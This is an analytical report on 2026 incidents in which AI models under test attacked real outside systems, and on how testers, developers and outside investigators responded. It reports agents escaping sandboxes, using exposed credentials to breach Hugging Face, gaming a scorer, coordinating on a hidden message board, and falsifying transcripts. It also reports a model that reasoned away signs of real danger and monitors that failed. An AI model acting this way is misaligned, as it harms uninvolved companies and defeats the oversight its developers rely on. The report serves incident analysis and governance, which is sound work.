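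Irregular could have shortened that wait. On 7 August, it declined to say whether any other clients had been affected (Martin, 2026, *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*), although it had known about Google for at least a week. Its post-mortem later that month said it had waited for public comments from "all relevant customers", but Google had not commented publicly. A reader of the post would reasonably have concluded that only Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta were affected.

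The victims depended almost entirely on the testers to tell them about the intrusions. Neither of the first two organisations Anthropic reached had noticed the intrusion, and Anthropic took longer to reach the third. In the earliest of the July cases, the victim went about three months without knowing. Whoever was hit in January could not have heard from Anthropic before August. OpenAI, Google and Irregular all say the affected organisations have been told, but give no dates.

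### How a shared fault differs from separate ones

The open connection is a clear example of a common-mode failure. Suppose, using invented numbers, that any test environment has a 5 per cent chance each year of developing a fault this serious. If four developers each build their own, there is a 19 per cent chance that at least one environment develops a fault and almost no chance that all four do. If they share one environment, the chance of a fault falls to 5 per cent, but a fault affects all four developers. The average number of affected developers is 0.2 a year in both cases.

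Sharing auditors makes harmful incidents rarer but larger, without necessarily increasing the total harm, and it can interrupt testing across the industry. Irregular cut off internet access for every model it was testing, according to a source quoted in Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026). Anthropic stopped external hacking tests of its unreleased models for several weeks, Reuters reported. During such a pause, developers either delay their releases or release models knowing less about the risks.

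When developers share a provider, one developer's discovery can also protect the others. Anthropic's finding reached OpenAI through Irregular in two days. If the four companies had used separate environments with similar faults, each would have had to find its own fault, or read about Anthropic's and wonder whether it had the same problem.

The average would also fall if a specialist made fewer mistakes than four developers working alone. That is much of the reason for hiring one, but Irregular's case is poor evidence that specialists make fewer mistakes. Matthew Mittelsteadt of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy told Semafor that preventing internet access during a test is one of the "basic control measures". Matt Fredrikson, whose company Gray Swan also tests models before release, was more sympathetic and suggested the field probably needs new best practices. Mittelsteadt's criticism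 seems fair for this fault, because isolating a computer from the internet is an old problem, even when the computer runs new software.

### Why the provider should notice first

Irregular reports that incidents occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 of its advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps. It has not published the number of simulations, so outsiders cannot check the rate. The developers' accounts add up to at least 12 affected runs: seven at Anthropic, three at Google and at least one each at OpenAI and Meta. If the reported rate covers all these runs, Irregular must have run more than 120,000 advanced simulations.

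Such rare events are hard for a single client to find. As an invented example, suppose that exactly 1 in 10,000 runs has an incident, that runs are independent, and that each of four clients has 5,000 runs. The chance that one client's runs include at least one incident is 1 − 0.9999^5,000, or 39 per cent, so a client that read all its transcripts would probably find nothing wrong. Across the four clients' combined 20,000 runs, the chance is 1 − 0.9999^20,000, or 86 per cent.

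The provider has a larger advantage in recognising a pattern, which takes at least two incidents. In the same example, a single client has a 9 per cent chance of two or more incidents, and the four clients together have a 59 per cent chance.

A provider can easily lose this advantage. If its secrecy rules assign each client to a separate team and the teams never share findings, each team is no more likely to find an incident than the client it serves. With weak log review, a provider can do worse than a single client that reads all of its own runs. If the provider reads one run in 20, it examines 1,000 of the 20,000 and has only about a 10 per cent chance of finding an incident.

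Real incidents are less evenly spread than this. Four of Anthropic's affected runs came from the same exercise, so a client that used that exercise often could have several incidents while another had none. Pooling the records would still help, because the provider could compare clients who ran the faulty exercise with those who did not.

A client found the fault because of unrelated news about a competitor. A letter from US Rep. Casar's office argues that nothing in Anthropic's reply to earlier questions suggests Anthropic's own systems would ever have caught the incidents. Irregular had the clearest view of all the clients' runs, but it seems to have learned of the problem from Anthropic.

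Irregular's main explanation is that its logs are full of attacks because it asks the models to attack things. Ordinary security software raises alarms constantly in such an environment, and a person cannot read thousands of long transcripts. Irregular also usually delivers a set of tests within 48 to 72 hours, and Anthropic's affected runs each lasted roughly 10 to 34 hours. If runs of that length have to fit into that window, reviewers have little time to read the transcripts.

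This explains why Irregular might struggle to tell a permitted attack from a forbidden one, but it is a weaker excuse for missing the internet connection. Any successful outside connection from a network that should be sealed is a fault, and a program can check for one without understanding the attack.

Such a check would also require sharing few secrets. The staff who run the test network could see which outside addresses each run contacted without reading the model's answers or knowing whose model it was. An information barrier can therefore protect transcripts while letting one small team look for network faults across all clients.

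### One issue or several?

Irregular says in its post-mortem that all the public disclosures refer to the "same underlying issue", which came from a single evaluation scenario, and are "not materially separate incidents". When Google's case became public, Irregular extended this claim to all four developers. Constantin (2026), in *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart*, largely accepts it. She argues that the story is about managing a supplier, because one environment was badly configured, and not about what models can do, as it would be if four laboratories had lost control of four models.

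Anthropic's account does not fit the claim of a single scenario. Anthropic says that each of its three July incidents involved a different scenario, and only the attack on the similarly named company depended on the unlucky name. A better name would not have kept Mythos 5's harmful software off the public registry or stopped the research model from attacking an unrelated company. The common factor in the incidents was the open internet connection, which affected several exercises over months.

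Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, makes a related objection in The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem*: "A shared root cause is not the same thing as a single incident." Counting everything as one issue may help an engineer repair the network, but a company that lost data needs to know how many break-ins there were, when they happened and whose model was responsible. Irregular gave no total or dates, and described the affected cases in terms such as "a handful".

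Woodward also noticed that Irregular gives three explanations for the matching name: its staff missed the real website when they checked, the website was not widely known, and new websites can appear after a test has been designed. Irregular proposes checking names again before each run, which mainly addresses the third. The new check might also catch a name that staff missed the first time, but only if it is better than the old one.

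He also objected to Irregular's statement that it has no evidence that anyone breached a customer's systems. The statement is probably true, but Irregular's customers are the AI developers, and the victims were other companies. Justin Elze of the security firm TrustedSec said that Irregular should have solved its monitoring problems before offering the service. The Record also criticises the post for not saying whether the victims had been informed, though the version on Irregular's website does.

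The companies also disagree about how much blame belongs to the models. Irregular writes that the incident reveals nothing notable about any particular model, since most leading models could have exploited such a poorly protected website. Google denies that Gemini was misaligned. Anthropic initially took a similar position, describing its incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure.

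In September Anthropic revised that judgement. Its staff had rerun Mythos 5 from points in the transcript with different evidence. Making it clearer that the internet was real did not meaningfully change what the model did, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic concluded that the model had been reckless and had interpreted signs of danger in whatever way allowed it to continue. Opus 4.7 did better in a similar experiment, where it went ahead with the attack much less often when the researchers added clues that nobody had authorised it.

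Anthropic's revised account deserves more weight than the others because it goes against the company's interest and comes with a published transcript of the Mythos 5 run. But it does not reduce Irregular's responsibility, since Anthropic believes that none of the incidents would have happened if the network had been isolated as intended. The shared fault gave several models the same opportunity, and the harm depended on what each model did with it. Gemini reportedly stopped on its own in all three of its cases.

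### New conditions for testing

Irregular disabled the affected exercise and promised more manual review of models' actions and an internal team to challenge its security assumptions. It also plans a white paper on how to run such tests safely. The simplest fix is to cut off internet access entirely, but Irregular does not consider that a permanent solution. Lahav and Britain's AI Security Institute both argue that some hacking abilities can be tested properly only when a model has controlled access to a realistic online environment. Testers will therefore sometimes want internet access, which makes the details of the test setup more important.

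OpenAI announced in August that it would review how it handles outside tests, including how it identifies the riskier ones, agrees on their scope, and decides on requests for internet access or weaker safeguards. It would also set expectations for isolation, credential handling, monitoring, stopping a test and reporting incidents.

Anthropic made the changes announced in its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) before resuming external tests on 31 August. Captain Compliance's *Anthropic Resumes External AI Cybersecurity Testing After Claude Incidents* lists hardened sandboxes, real-time monitoring and stricter requirements for outside testers. Testers must now meet those requirements before they can run an unreleased Claude model without its hacking safeguards. According to ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents*, Anthropic also moved 150 product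 engineers to work mainly on security.

When several clients share a test environment, one client's demands can benefit the others. If Anthropic requires Irregular to harden a network that OpenAI also uses, OpenAI gets the improvement too. The other clients benefit only if they use the same equipment, so they gain nothing when a provider builds a separate, safer copy for its most demanding client.

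**An agreed description of the set-up.** Irregular plans to document each exercise's set-up and assumptions with its clients. Both sides would then agree on whether the model can reach the internet, which systems it may attack and which safeguards are off. The model needs some of this information too. Anthropic's instructions didn't tell Claude which systems were in scope, and Anthropic thinks Claude would probably not have gone online at all if they had. Mythos 5's behaviour suggests that clear instructions would help with some models more than others.

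**Stop conditions** are events that end a test automatically or oblige someone to end it. An obvious one is a connection to any address outside an approved list. Anthropic's incidents suggest that a run should also end when its target is unreachable, because at least two of them began when the model could not reach its intended target and looked for something else to attack. The January case suggests that the model should also have a way to give up.

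Anthropic tried several monitors on the old transcripts. Its new live monitors, which can block an action, reliably caught the behaviour. Another kind of monitor, which reads the model's written reasoning afterwards, missed the Mythos 5 incident because that reasoning led it to treat everything as simulated. An alarm on the network connection would not have had that weakness, because it would not rely on the model's own account.

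Three US agencies recommended some of the same measures in October. The National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* describes their list of ten voluntary practices, which include routing all connections through a monitored gateway with a strict list of permitted addresses. The agencies also advise developers to assess the risks before each run, build ways to stop an agent quickly, and expect agents to frequently find and exploit configuration mistakes.

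Clients could enforce such conditions by switching providers, but none seems to have done so. Irregular's technology chief, Omer Nevo, told Globes that the company had lost no clients over the incidents and that its relationships with them had become stronger. The developers may have been satisfied with the repairs, and they may have had few alternatives, since few companies can do this work. A provider that keeps all its clients after a failure on this scale has little commercial reason to fear another, so the contracts have to provide more of the incentive to prevent one.

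### Notice to every client, and a right to look back

Most testing contracts cover one job at a time, so a client hears about a problem only if it affected that client's data, passwords or test. In an SC Media commentary, a security specialist proposes basing notice on the equipment used instead. A provider that finds a serious fault in a system would have to inform every client whose tests passed through it, even if it found the fault during somebody else's test.

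The notice would list the affected runs and their dates, the control that failed, and whether the runs made any outside connections. It would also include which evidence the provider has examined and what is still missing. It would not need to name any other client. The recipients might guess who else was involved, because there are only a few large developers, but they would learn nothing about a rival's model.

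Irregular gave its clients this kind of warning within days, though nothing published shows whether its contracts required it to. A contractual duty to warn would matter most when the client that found the fault wanted to keep it quiet and could claim the discovery as its own confidential information. A contract can prevent that dispute by stating that the provider may share facts about its own equipment. The same clause could let the provider tell the public about a fault without identifying anyone, so that disclosure would not have to wait for the slowest client.

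A notice sent in July does not tell a client which of its January tests were affected, so the SC Media commentary proposes a second right. When a provider discovers a serious fault, a client could ask it to check all of the client's earlier runs and report which ones used the faulty configuration. The author expects this to be difficult unless the provider prepares for it, because old logs get deleted and configurations change without anyone recording which tests used them.

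In July, Anthropic used AI agents to search for runs that might have had internet access, but the search missed a group that did, including the January break-in, the company's fourth incident. Anthropic found these runs only in August, while gathering transcripts for METR to examine. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no further incidents of similar severity. An automatic first pass picked out 9.2 million transcripts with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those.

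The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts* points out that almost no other developer could search on that scale, and that legal duties to report an incident begin only when a company knows about it. A smaller client of the same provider could have an incident in its records and never find it. A right to have the provider check would help such a client most, because the provider, which ran the tests, would do the work.

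The provider can do that work quickly only if it keeps a dated record of every run. According to the commentary, the record should include the version of the test environment, the targets, the model and its safeguards, and whether other clients were using the same system. It should also include the effective network policy, meaning what the machines could reach in practice. A record copied from the test plan would have shown no internet access for every run that went wrong.

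## Outside investigation after an incident: Hugging Face and Anthropic

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face from a test environment that OpenAI ran itself, so OpenAI held most of the evidence about its own failure. It was running ExploitGym, which tests how well models can exploit software flaws, with the usual safeguards against hacking switched off. The agents got out of their sandboxes through an internal service for installing software, then used credentials they found exposed on the internet to get into Hugging Face's systems. An unreleased research model did most of this, with some help from GPT-5.6 Sol.

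### Who did what in the response

An incident response has six stages: detecting the event, containing it, notifying those affected, preserving the evidence, finding the cause and verifying that the repair works. One stage can interfere with another, for example when a responder wipes a compromised machine to contain an intrusion and destroys evidence of it.

OpenAI disclosed the incident in a post on 21 July (OpenAI, 2026) and gave a fuller account in a technical report on 26 August. Most of the table below comes from these two documents. Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* mentions the outside forensic specialists who helped Hugging Face.

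| Stage | Hugging Face | OpenAI | Outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detect | Found the intruder on its own systems | Noticed suspicious activity on 19 July and linked it to the attack on 20 July | None reported |
| Contain | Stopped the agents on its own systems | Took first measures on 20 July; later deactivated and encrypted the research model | None reported |
| Notify | Told the public on 16 July | Told Hugging Face on 20 July, the public on 21 July, and owners of other services the agents had used | None reported |
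| Preserve evidence | Kept records of the agents' actions | Kept transcripts and messages, and the storage of a service the agents had taken over | None reported |
| Find the cause | Reconstructed the attack on its systems | Ran its own investigation | CrowdStrike, a security company, checked OpenAI's main findings; METR and Redwood Research studied the agents' behaviour; forensic specialists helped Hugging Face |
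| Verify the repair | Worked with OpenAI on repairs | Published a plan of action | CrowdStrike advised on changes; JFrog, which makes the software service, fixed flaws in it |

OpenAI had missed earlier chances to prevent the attack. In late May one of its teams saw agents leaving messages for one another and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June an alarm led responders to an ExploitGym run whose agents were probing the internal network, and on-call staff advised that the run could continue. On 5 July, after heavy use by the agents had knocked out the software service, responders found that someone had taken administrator control of it. OpenAI took the service offline, closed the gaps it knew about and restarted the tests on 7 July. The leaders handling the response had not understood that the agents were using a message board, or why that mattered, and by the evening of 8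 July the agents had built a new one.

OpenAI concedes that some of these signals could have led to an earlier response. Alarms went off in June and early July, so the failure was mostly in how people interpreted them. The next alarm came on 19 July, six days after the attack on Hugging Face had ended. OpenAI had contacted Hugging Face on 17 July as a worried customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data, according to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*.

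Verification is the least complete stage. Willison (2026) points out in *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* that JFrog's release notes credit OpenAI with reporting eight flaws, but those fixes cover only one piece of software. In October METR published the results of a three-week exercise in which one of its employees and one from Redwood Research attacked OpenAI's internal monitoring system and found several new weaknesses. The exercise was at least a partial check on the changes OpenAI had promised after the incident, which included better monitoring.

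### Six days at OpenAI

The report of the outside investigation appeared on the same day as OpenAI's technical report. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes six days of work on OpenAI's premises. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra are METR employees, and Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety group Redwood Research joined them as a METR contractor.

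OpenAI originally planned a single visit, from 29 to 31 July. In its first private report, the team raised questions about how OpenAI had put the data together, so the company invited the team back for a second visit on 5 and 6 August. In its second report, the team pointed out that the data was incomplete, and OpenAI provided a fuller set for a third visit on 15 and 16 August.

By the end, the three investigators had more than 70,000 messages and files from the agents' main message board, and about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' unedited reasoning. They could not read all of this themselves, so they gave most of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable, and used about $400,000 in free credits from OpenAI. Many of these AI analysts ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack. In one case, an attacking agent had submitted a malicious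 change to Hugging Face's code under an innocent description, and the AI analyst's summary did not make clear that the description was deceptive.

### Why the agents attacked

OpenAI had unintentionally given many agents impossible tasks. In ExploitGym, an agent must retrieve a flag by using a particular flaw, and some of those flaws cannot be exploited. Within hours of finding one another, the agents worked out how ExploitGym generates its flags, so they could produce the right answer to any task.

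But the agents thought that would not be enough. They inferred from the published paper on ExploitGym that an automatic scorer would read their transcripts and fail any agent that had got its flag by the wrong route. Wijk and colleagues understand that OpenAI never put this check in place, so the agents spent days trying to fool a scorer that would have accepted their answers. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, not to steal the answers.

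About 1,200 of the tens of thousands of agents that OpenAI launched used the message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. One agent, which called itself PHASEONE followed by a suffix that OpenAI removed, sent roughly a tenth of all assignments on the board while it was active. The investigators picked 30 agents at random and found that 9 had at some point worked on something that traced back to PHASEONE. Other agents risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the group. According to Platformer, a search of the transcripts found only between three and six agents that briefly considered telling a person.

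The agents also tampered with the evidence. In about 7 per cent of the transcripts, an agent had at some point made its record show one command while it ran another. In a summary published a day later under the same title, Greenblatt (2026) writes that the examples the team saw were all small tests and easy to spot. The team did not see any agent alter the original records behind the transcripts, and the agents rarely seemed to be trying to deceive people rather than the scorer. This is fairly reassuring about this set of transcripts, though successful forgeries would be the hardest to find.

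### What OpenAI removed and what nobody could check

OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report except the general scope and terms of the engagement. The private version quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning. OpenAI allowed 30 of these quotations in the public version, and the investigators paraphrased others. OpenAI also withheld some figures on transcript length. The report opens with a statement that OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions, except where the text notes it. Readers therefore know roughly where material is missing, but they have to trust the investigators about its importance.

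The limits on scope restricted the investigation more than the redactions did. The agreement allowed seven questions, all about the agents' behaviour, reasoning and collaboration. It excluded how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, how far the agents had got into its systems, how well OpenAI had investigated, and whether its planned repairs were adequate. The agreed period ran from 26 June to 13 July, but nearly all the transcripts dated from 7 July or later. Agents had been using message boards during training since May, before the period began, and they continued to compromise OpenAI's own infrastructure after it ended.

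The investigators also could not run the research model that had done most of the damage. OpenAI had shut off access to it and said that its own researchers could not use it either. GPT-5.6 Sol was available, but Greenblatt estimates that it accounted for only about 5 per cent of the activity. The investigators could read what the research model had written, but could not run it again in a similar situation to test whether changing the task would have stopped it.

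### The same attack in OpenAI's report

The outside investigators wrote 91 pages about roughly one week, and OpenAI wrote 37 about more than two months. OpenAI traces the behaviour to 8 May, when an agent in training tried to reach online files that it needed for a spreadsheet task. Four days later another agent left a note in the software service: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" Other agents found such notes and began to reply. The research model's later training took place while agents had this message board and unintended internet access. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* highlights OpenAI's finding that training had sometimes rewarded agents for exploiting their environment.

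This history is probably the most important part of either report for anyone trying to prevent a repeat, but the outside team could not check it. The public has only OpenAI's account of the behaviour's origins.

The outside investigators changed the account of the agents' motive. In July OpenAI wrote that the models had broken into Hugging Face to obtain test solutions, and its August report still describes agents searching there for solutions and other useful material. If that were the whole explanation, better protection for answer keys might be a sensible repair, but it would have done little to stop agents that already had the answers and wanted to fool a scorer. Removing impossible tasks and protecting the logs would address that motive more directly. OpenAI's own figures are consistent with this. Forlini reports that 93 per cent of the tasks discussed on the board came from the hardest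 22 per cent. She also notes that OpenAI left out the instructions it had given the agents, which would help outsiders judge how far the test encouraged the behaviour.

The two reports cannot fully confirm each other, because both depend on OpenAI's records and OpenAI used the outsiders' findings in its own report. The outsiders did not see that report before publication. Hugging Face's technical timeline, published in late July, is a better cross-check because it draws on the victim's own systems. But those systems recorded only what the agents did there, so the evidence about the agents' reasons and the start of the attack comes from OpenAI.

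### METR's proposal for finding causes

On 28 July, the day before its staff first arrived at OpenAI, METR published a proposal for much more thorough investigations. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, developers would systematically log cases in which agents act against their users' or developers' intentions. The most serious cases would get a deeper investigation, led or at least reviewed in depth by independent researchers. METR had already documented 44 incidents of this kind in its assessment of four developers.

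Investigators would first establish which models took part, under what conditions, with which safeguards on, and how the models' reasoning developed. They would examine whether the agents deceived people or colluded, and whether they would have done something worse in slightly different circumstances. They would then try to trace the behaviour to particular training runs, find out whether it emerged suddenly, and judge whether the developer's planned repairs would remove it.

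To do this, METR wants investigators to be able to run every model involved and reproduce the behaviour. They would also need complete transcripts or the original test environments, interviews with staff, and permission to run automated searches over the training data. A deeper study could include ablation, in which researchers leave out part of the training data to see whether the behaviour changes. METR expects a full investigation to take weeks or months, and suggests a narrower one could establish basic facts sooner.

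By this measure, the work at OpenAI was a good preliminary investigation. The investigators had transcripts, conversations with staff and enough computing power to analyse a huge record quickly. They did not have the main model, the training history or any mandate to judge the repairs.

### METR at Anthropic

Anthropic gave METR more time. Under an agreement Anthropic announced in September, METR has eight weeks to investigate all four break-ins by Claude models during Irregular's tests, and the two sides can extend that period. Anthropic says it intends to give METR as much time as METR considers necessary. METR may read transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and Anthropic's employees may share confidential information with it. Anthropic's summary of the agreement does not mention running the models or searching the training data.

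The announcement leaves out a separate case in which Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the internet during a test by Britain's AI Security Institute. Unlike in Irregular's test, the model was deliberately given internet access. Anthropic plans to assess this case as well.

METR does not appear to have published any findings yet. On 23 November, its list of publications included no report on the incidents, although the list also omitted the Hugging Face report. If the eight weeks began with the announcement, they ended on 4 November. METR published a report on the speed of Anthropic's research the next day, but The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* describes that report as separate from the incident investigation.

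The investigation was useful before it formally began, because gathering transcripts for it revealed the January break-in. A company preparing evidence for an outsider has a reason to check what it left out the first time.

METR could test several findings in Anthropic's own assessment. Anthropic's researchers built a simulation of the Mythos 5 incident, in which that model took a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, compared with about 30 per cent for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. The newer models did so only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated, so the figures may not carry over to real systems. Anthropic found no single cause for Mythos 5's biased reasoning, but it suspects that changes to training explain the improvement in later models. An outsider would need access to the training data to judge that explanation.

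Anthropic now thinks, partly because of its reruns of the models, that it should not have made strong claims in July about what Claude believed based only on what Claude said it believed. This bears on the investigation at OpenAI, where Wijk and colleagues inferred the agents' motives largely from their written reasoning and could not run this kind of experiment on the main model. The agents' actions still give the investigators' account some support, since agents trying only to get answers had little reason to build elaborate ways of tricking a scorer.

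A second investigation by METR makes the two cases easier to compare. Anthropic reports that each of its incidents involved one agent that worked alone and did not try to hide evidence, while OpenAI's agents worked in their hundreds and tampered with their records. If METR applies the same definitions to both, readers can be more confident that the difference is real. But a weakness in METR's methods, such as its reliance on AI analysts, could affect both investigations. A different organisation would have to examine the same transcripts to test for that.

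### Investigation by invitation

OpenAI chose its investigators, agreed to their questions, and could keep non-public facts out of their report. METR took no fee. In August it announced that it had raised commitments of around $71 million, partly for investigating incidents. It depends on developers mainly for access.

Wijk and colleagues acknowledge that they knew their report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders after the next serious incident, and that this affected their judgement during drafting, editing and redaction. They also changed emphasis and tone after comments from OpenAI. They stand by their substantive conclusions, which are unflattering, but readers cannot tell which passages would otherwise have been harsher.

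The arrangement did have advantages. OpenAI let the team in while its own investigation was still under way, and provided more data after complaints that some was missing. An unwelcome investigator might have got less, at least at first.

The bigger weakness is that invited investigators see only the incidents a developer chooses to show them. In early September Reuters revealed that OpenAI's agents had hijacked a German-language wiki and other sites. OpenAI had chosen not to disclose this, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic reports fourth cybersecurity incident with early version of Claude*. Two experts quoted by Common Dreams, Arnold and Llerena, argue for a federal body that could compel companies to produce documents and testimony, and bring in specialists such as METR. As far as they know, everyone who examined the Hugging Face incident did so with OpenAI's consent.

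A contract signed before any incident would be a smaller step. It could define which incidents trigger an investigation, set a minimum level of access and limit redactions to listed categories. The developer would still have to consent, but it would do so before knowing what the investigator would find.

### Evidence that disappears

When the investigators reached OpenAI, sixteen days after the attack on Hugging Face ended, earlier traces were already at risk. OpenAI's rebuild of the compromised software service in July had unintentionally cleared the agents' first message board. OpenAI had preserved the service's storage, so the old messages may survive, but the outside team worked mainly on the replacement board. Locking away the research model was a reasonable safety measure, and encryption need not destroy it, but an investigator who cannot run the model has lost some of the best evidence.

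Ordinary security investigators also face deleted logs and hasty repairs. When the suspect is an AI agent, it may also have edited the record of its own reasoning or actions. In October METR argued that developers should protect the tools they use to observe agents as carefully as they protect other critical security systems. Keeping copies of the records where agents cannot reach them would help, as would records held by someone else, which Hugging Face had only because it was the victim.

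Anthropic's case shows the value of keeping old transcripts, since those from the January runs still existed in August. But an investigator who received only the results of the company's first search would not have known about them. An outside team needs a list of everything the developer holds, including material the developer considers irrelevant.

### Investigating a company that METR had already assessed

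METR had tested GPT-5.6 Sol before its release and published a summary on 26 June, twelve days before the agents set up their message board in July. In May, METR had judged that agents inside the four companies it studied could not hide a large unauthorised operation from an active investigation. Within two months, hundreds of OpenAI's agents coordinated for days without OpenAI stopping them.

That does not prove METR wrong, since nobody was actively investigating while it happened. But METR has an interest in that reading of events, because an investigator who assessed a company before an accident may be reluctant to find that the warning signs were already there.

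The same problem arises at Anthropic. In March METR reviewed the company's report on sabotage risks from Claude Opus 4.6, an early version of which had broken into outside systems in January, and published a test of Anthropic's internal monitoring. Neither project was meant to search Irregular's tests for break-ins, but investigators might reasonably ask whether either should have looked more widely. METR was also studying Anthropic's research from mid-August to late October, which overlapped with the incident investigation. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes METR's finding that Anthropic's public risk report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring". METR was evidently willing to criticise Anthropic, but this does not show that it would criticise its own earlier work.

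A team that already knows how a company monitors its agents can start work much sooner. METR could keep most of the benefits of this familiarity by lending its expertise to an investigation that someone else leads. At a minimum, people who did not work on the earlier assessments should decide whether those assessments missed anything. Greenblatt came from another organisation, but he worked as a METR contractor, so his view was not fully independent of METR's.

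### No outside responders on call

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has described having an outside team under contract before the incident to help stop misbehaving agents. CrowdStrike advised OpenAI from the early days of the response, but OpenAI says CrowdStrike's role was to check the company's understanding of what had happened. METR began studying the behaviour only after it had ended. Anthropic's runs ended long before anyone knew there was a problem to contain.

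Such a team would have been most useful to OpenAI on 27 June, when OpenAI's staff saw the alarm and let the test continue. Their decision is easier to understand because an agent in a hacking test is supposed to probe networks. A responder would need enough experience with AI agents to tell an expected attack from an escape. A contract could give the team a working connection to the logs, a list of events that OpenAI must report to it, and the phone numbers of people who can shut a system down.

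A team serving several developers could also pass warnings between them. In May, OpenAI's staff saw agents using an improvised message board, but the company didn't describe it publicly until August. A shared responder whose contracts allowed anonymous warnings could have told other developers in June to check for similar behaviour.

Developers would have to pay for standby capacity even in quiet months, and they would take on new risks. Like METR, a responder with access to several companies would attract hackers, and one mistaken order to stop could waste an expensive training run. A power to pause only a single run for a few hours, while a senior employee reviews the evidence, would reduce that last risk and might have been enough on 27 June.

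## Anthropic's embedded evaluators

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the AI industry to improve its models more slowly. As a first step, he wanted each leading company to allow outside evaluators to work within it, and he committed Anthropic to doing so whatever its competitors did. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, promised the same day to match that commitment, as Zvi Mowshowitz recalls in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

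*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) quotes Amodei's promise to give "ongoing, employee-like access to a team of embedded third-party evaluators", for which he named METR as an example. The team would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess the alignment of training processes as well as finished models. Amodei called this the key step in making it possible to verify any promise to slow down. Without it, a company that claimed to have slowed its research would hold nearly all the evidence for that claim.

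The companies were slower to agree on who would control publication. Amodei had said evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI endorsed "editorial independence" a few days later. But two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that both companies were still seeking strict editorial control on 5 October. By 8 October, Anthropic seemed to have softened its position in talks with some evaluators. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all of its discussions. It said that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their own conclusions and publications, while it kept a right to approve reports by new evaluators.

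One week later, on 15 October, Anthropic announced that a team from METR had started work inside the company.

### Three tiers of evaluator

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the company cannot publish everything relevant to its safety work, because some of it would help malicious actors and some, such as details of computing and training, is commercially sensitive. Evaluators are supposed to see this material on the public's behalf and publish their evidence and conclusions.

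According to Clubic, Anthropic thinks evaluators need independence from the company, access that extends to training and safeguards, freedom to publish, and the expertise to notice when a test has gone wrong, for instance because the model is only pretending to be aligned. Anthropic does not give every evaluator full access or full freedom to publish. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, a Reuters story, describes three tiers.

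| Tier | Evaluator | What the evaluator may see | Who approves publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | SecureBio | What Anthropic provides for a narrow investigation | Anthropic |
| Second | None reported | More information than in the first tier | Nobody, but Anthropic can require certain redactions |
| Third | METR | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk assessors see, with some exclusions | Nobody, but Anthropic can require certain redactions |

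SecureBio is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more access and wider publication rights afterwards. Accenture, which Anthropic appointed in September, also starts with limited rights.

Clubic reports that new evaluators start at a low level so that Anthropic can check whether they can keep secrets and have the skills and resources for the work. That is a sensible precaution, but it gives Anthropic a lot of influence over newcomers. SecureBio needs the company's approval both to publish its review and to move up. An evaluator in that position has a reason to soften its criticism even if nobody asks it to. Anthropic could reduce the problem by publishing its criteria for promotion and limiting them to security and competence. An evaluator that met the criteria and was still turned down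 could then say so.

### What METR's team may see

The METR team has six members. Anthropic has given them office space, company computers and internal tools roughly equivalent to those of its own risk assessment teams. The tools may matter more than the office space, because people who can search a company's systems themselves depend less on someone else's judgment of what is relevant. When outsiders investigated the Hugging Face attack, they worked from data that OpenAI had put together, and it took three visits to get a reasonably complete set. Company computers also help Anthropic, because its files can stay on machines it controls instead of moving to METR's, which had two security near-misses earlier in 2026 (METR, 2026).

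Anthropic's employees may talk to the embedded evaluators as they would to a colleague who works on alignment risk, according to Infobae. The evaluators can therefore ask for the reasons behind a decision, which documents often omit. The day before the announcement, METR proposed that developers also allow private interviews with staff. An engineer who thinks her manager ignored a warning may be unwilling to say so in front of that manager or in a message on a company system. NDTV reports the proposal but does not say whether Anthropic accepted it.

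METR still cannot see customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture. Withholding customer data protects customers' privacy, but it probably means that METR must rely on Anthropic's summaries to learn how Claude behaves when customers use it. Withholding privileged material is normal for any company, but it could cause problems after an accident, because companies often have lawyers direct their internal investigations, and some of the resulting documents may then be privileged. METR would have no easy way to check whether a document was correctly labelled as privileged.

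Clubic reports that Anthropic fears leaks because the evaluators may also work for other companies. A model's architecture is its design, including what its layers do and how information passes between them. A valuable design idea might fit into a sentence or two, so an evaluator could pass it to a competitor without taking any files. A competitor who heard that a certain design worked could skip many failed experiments.

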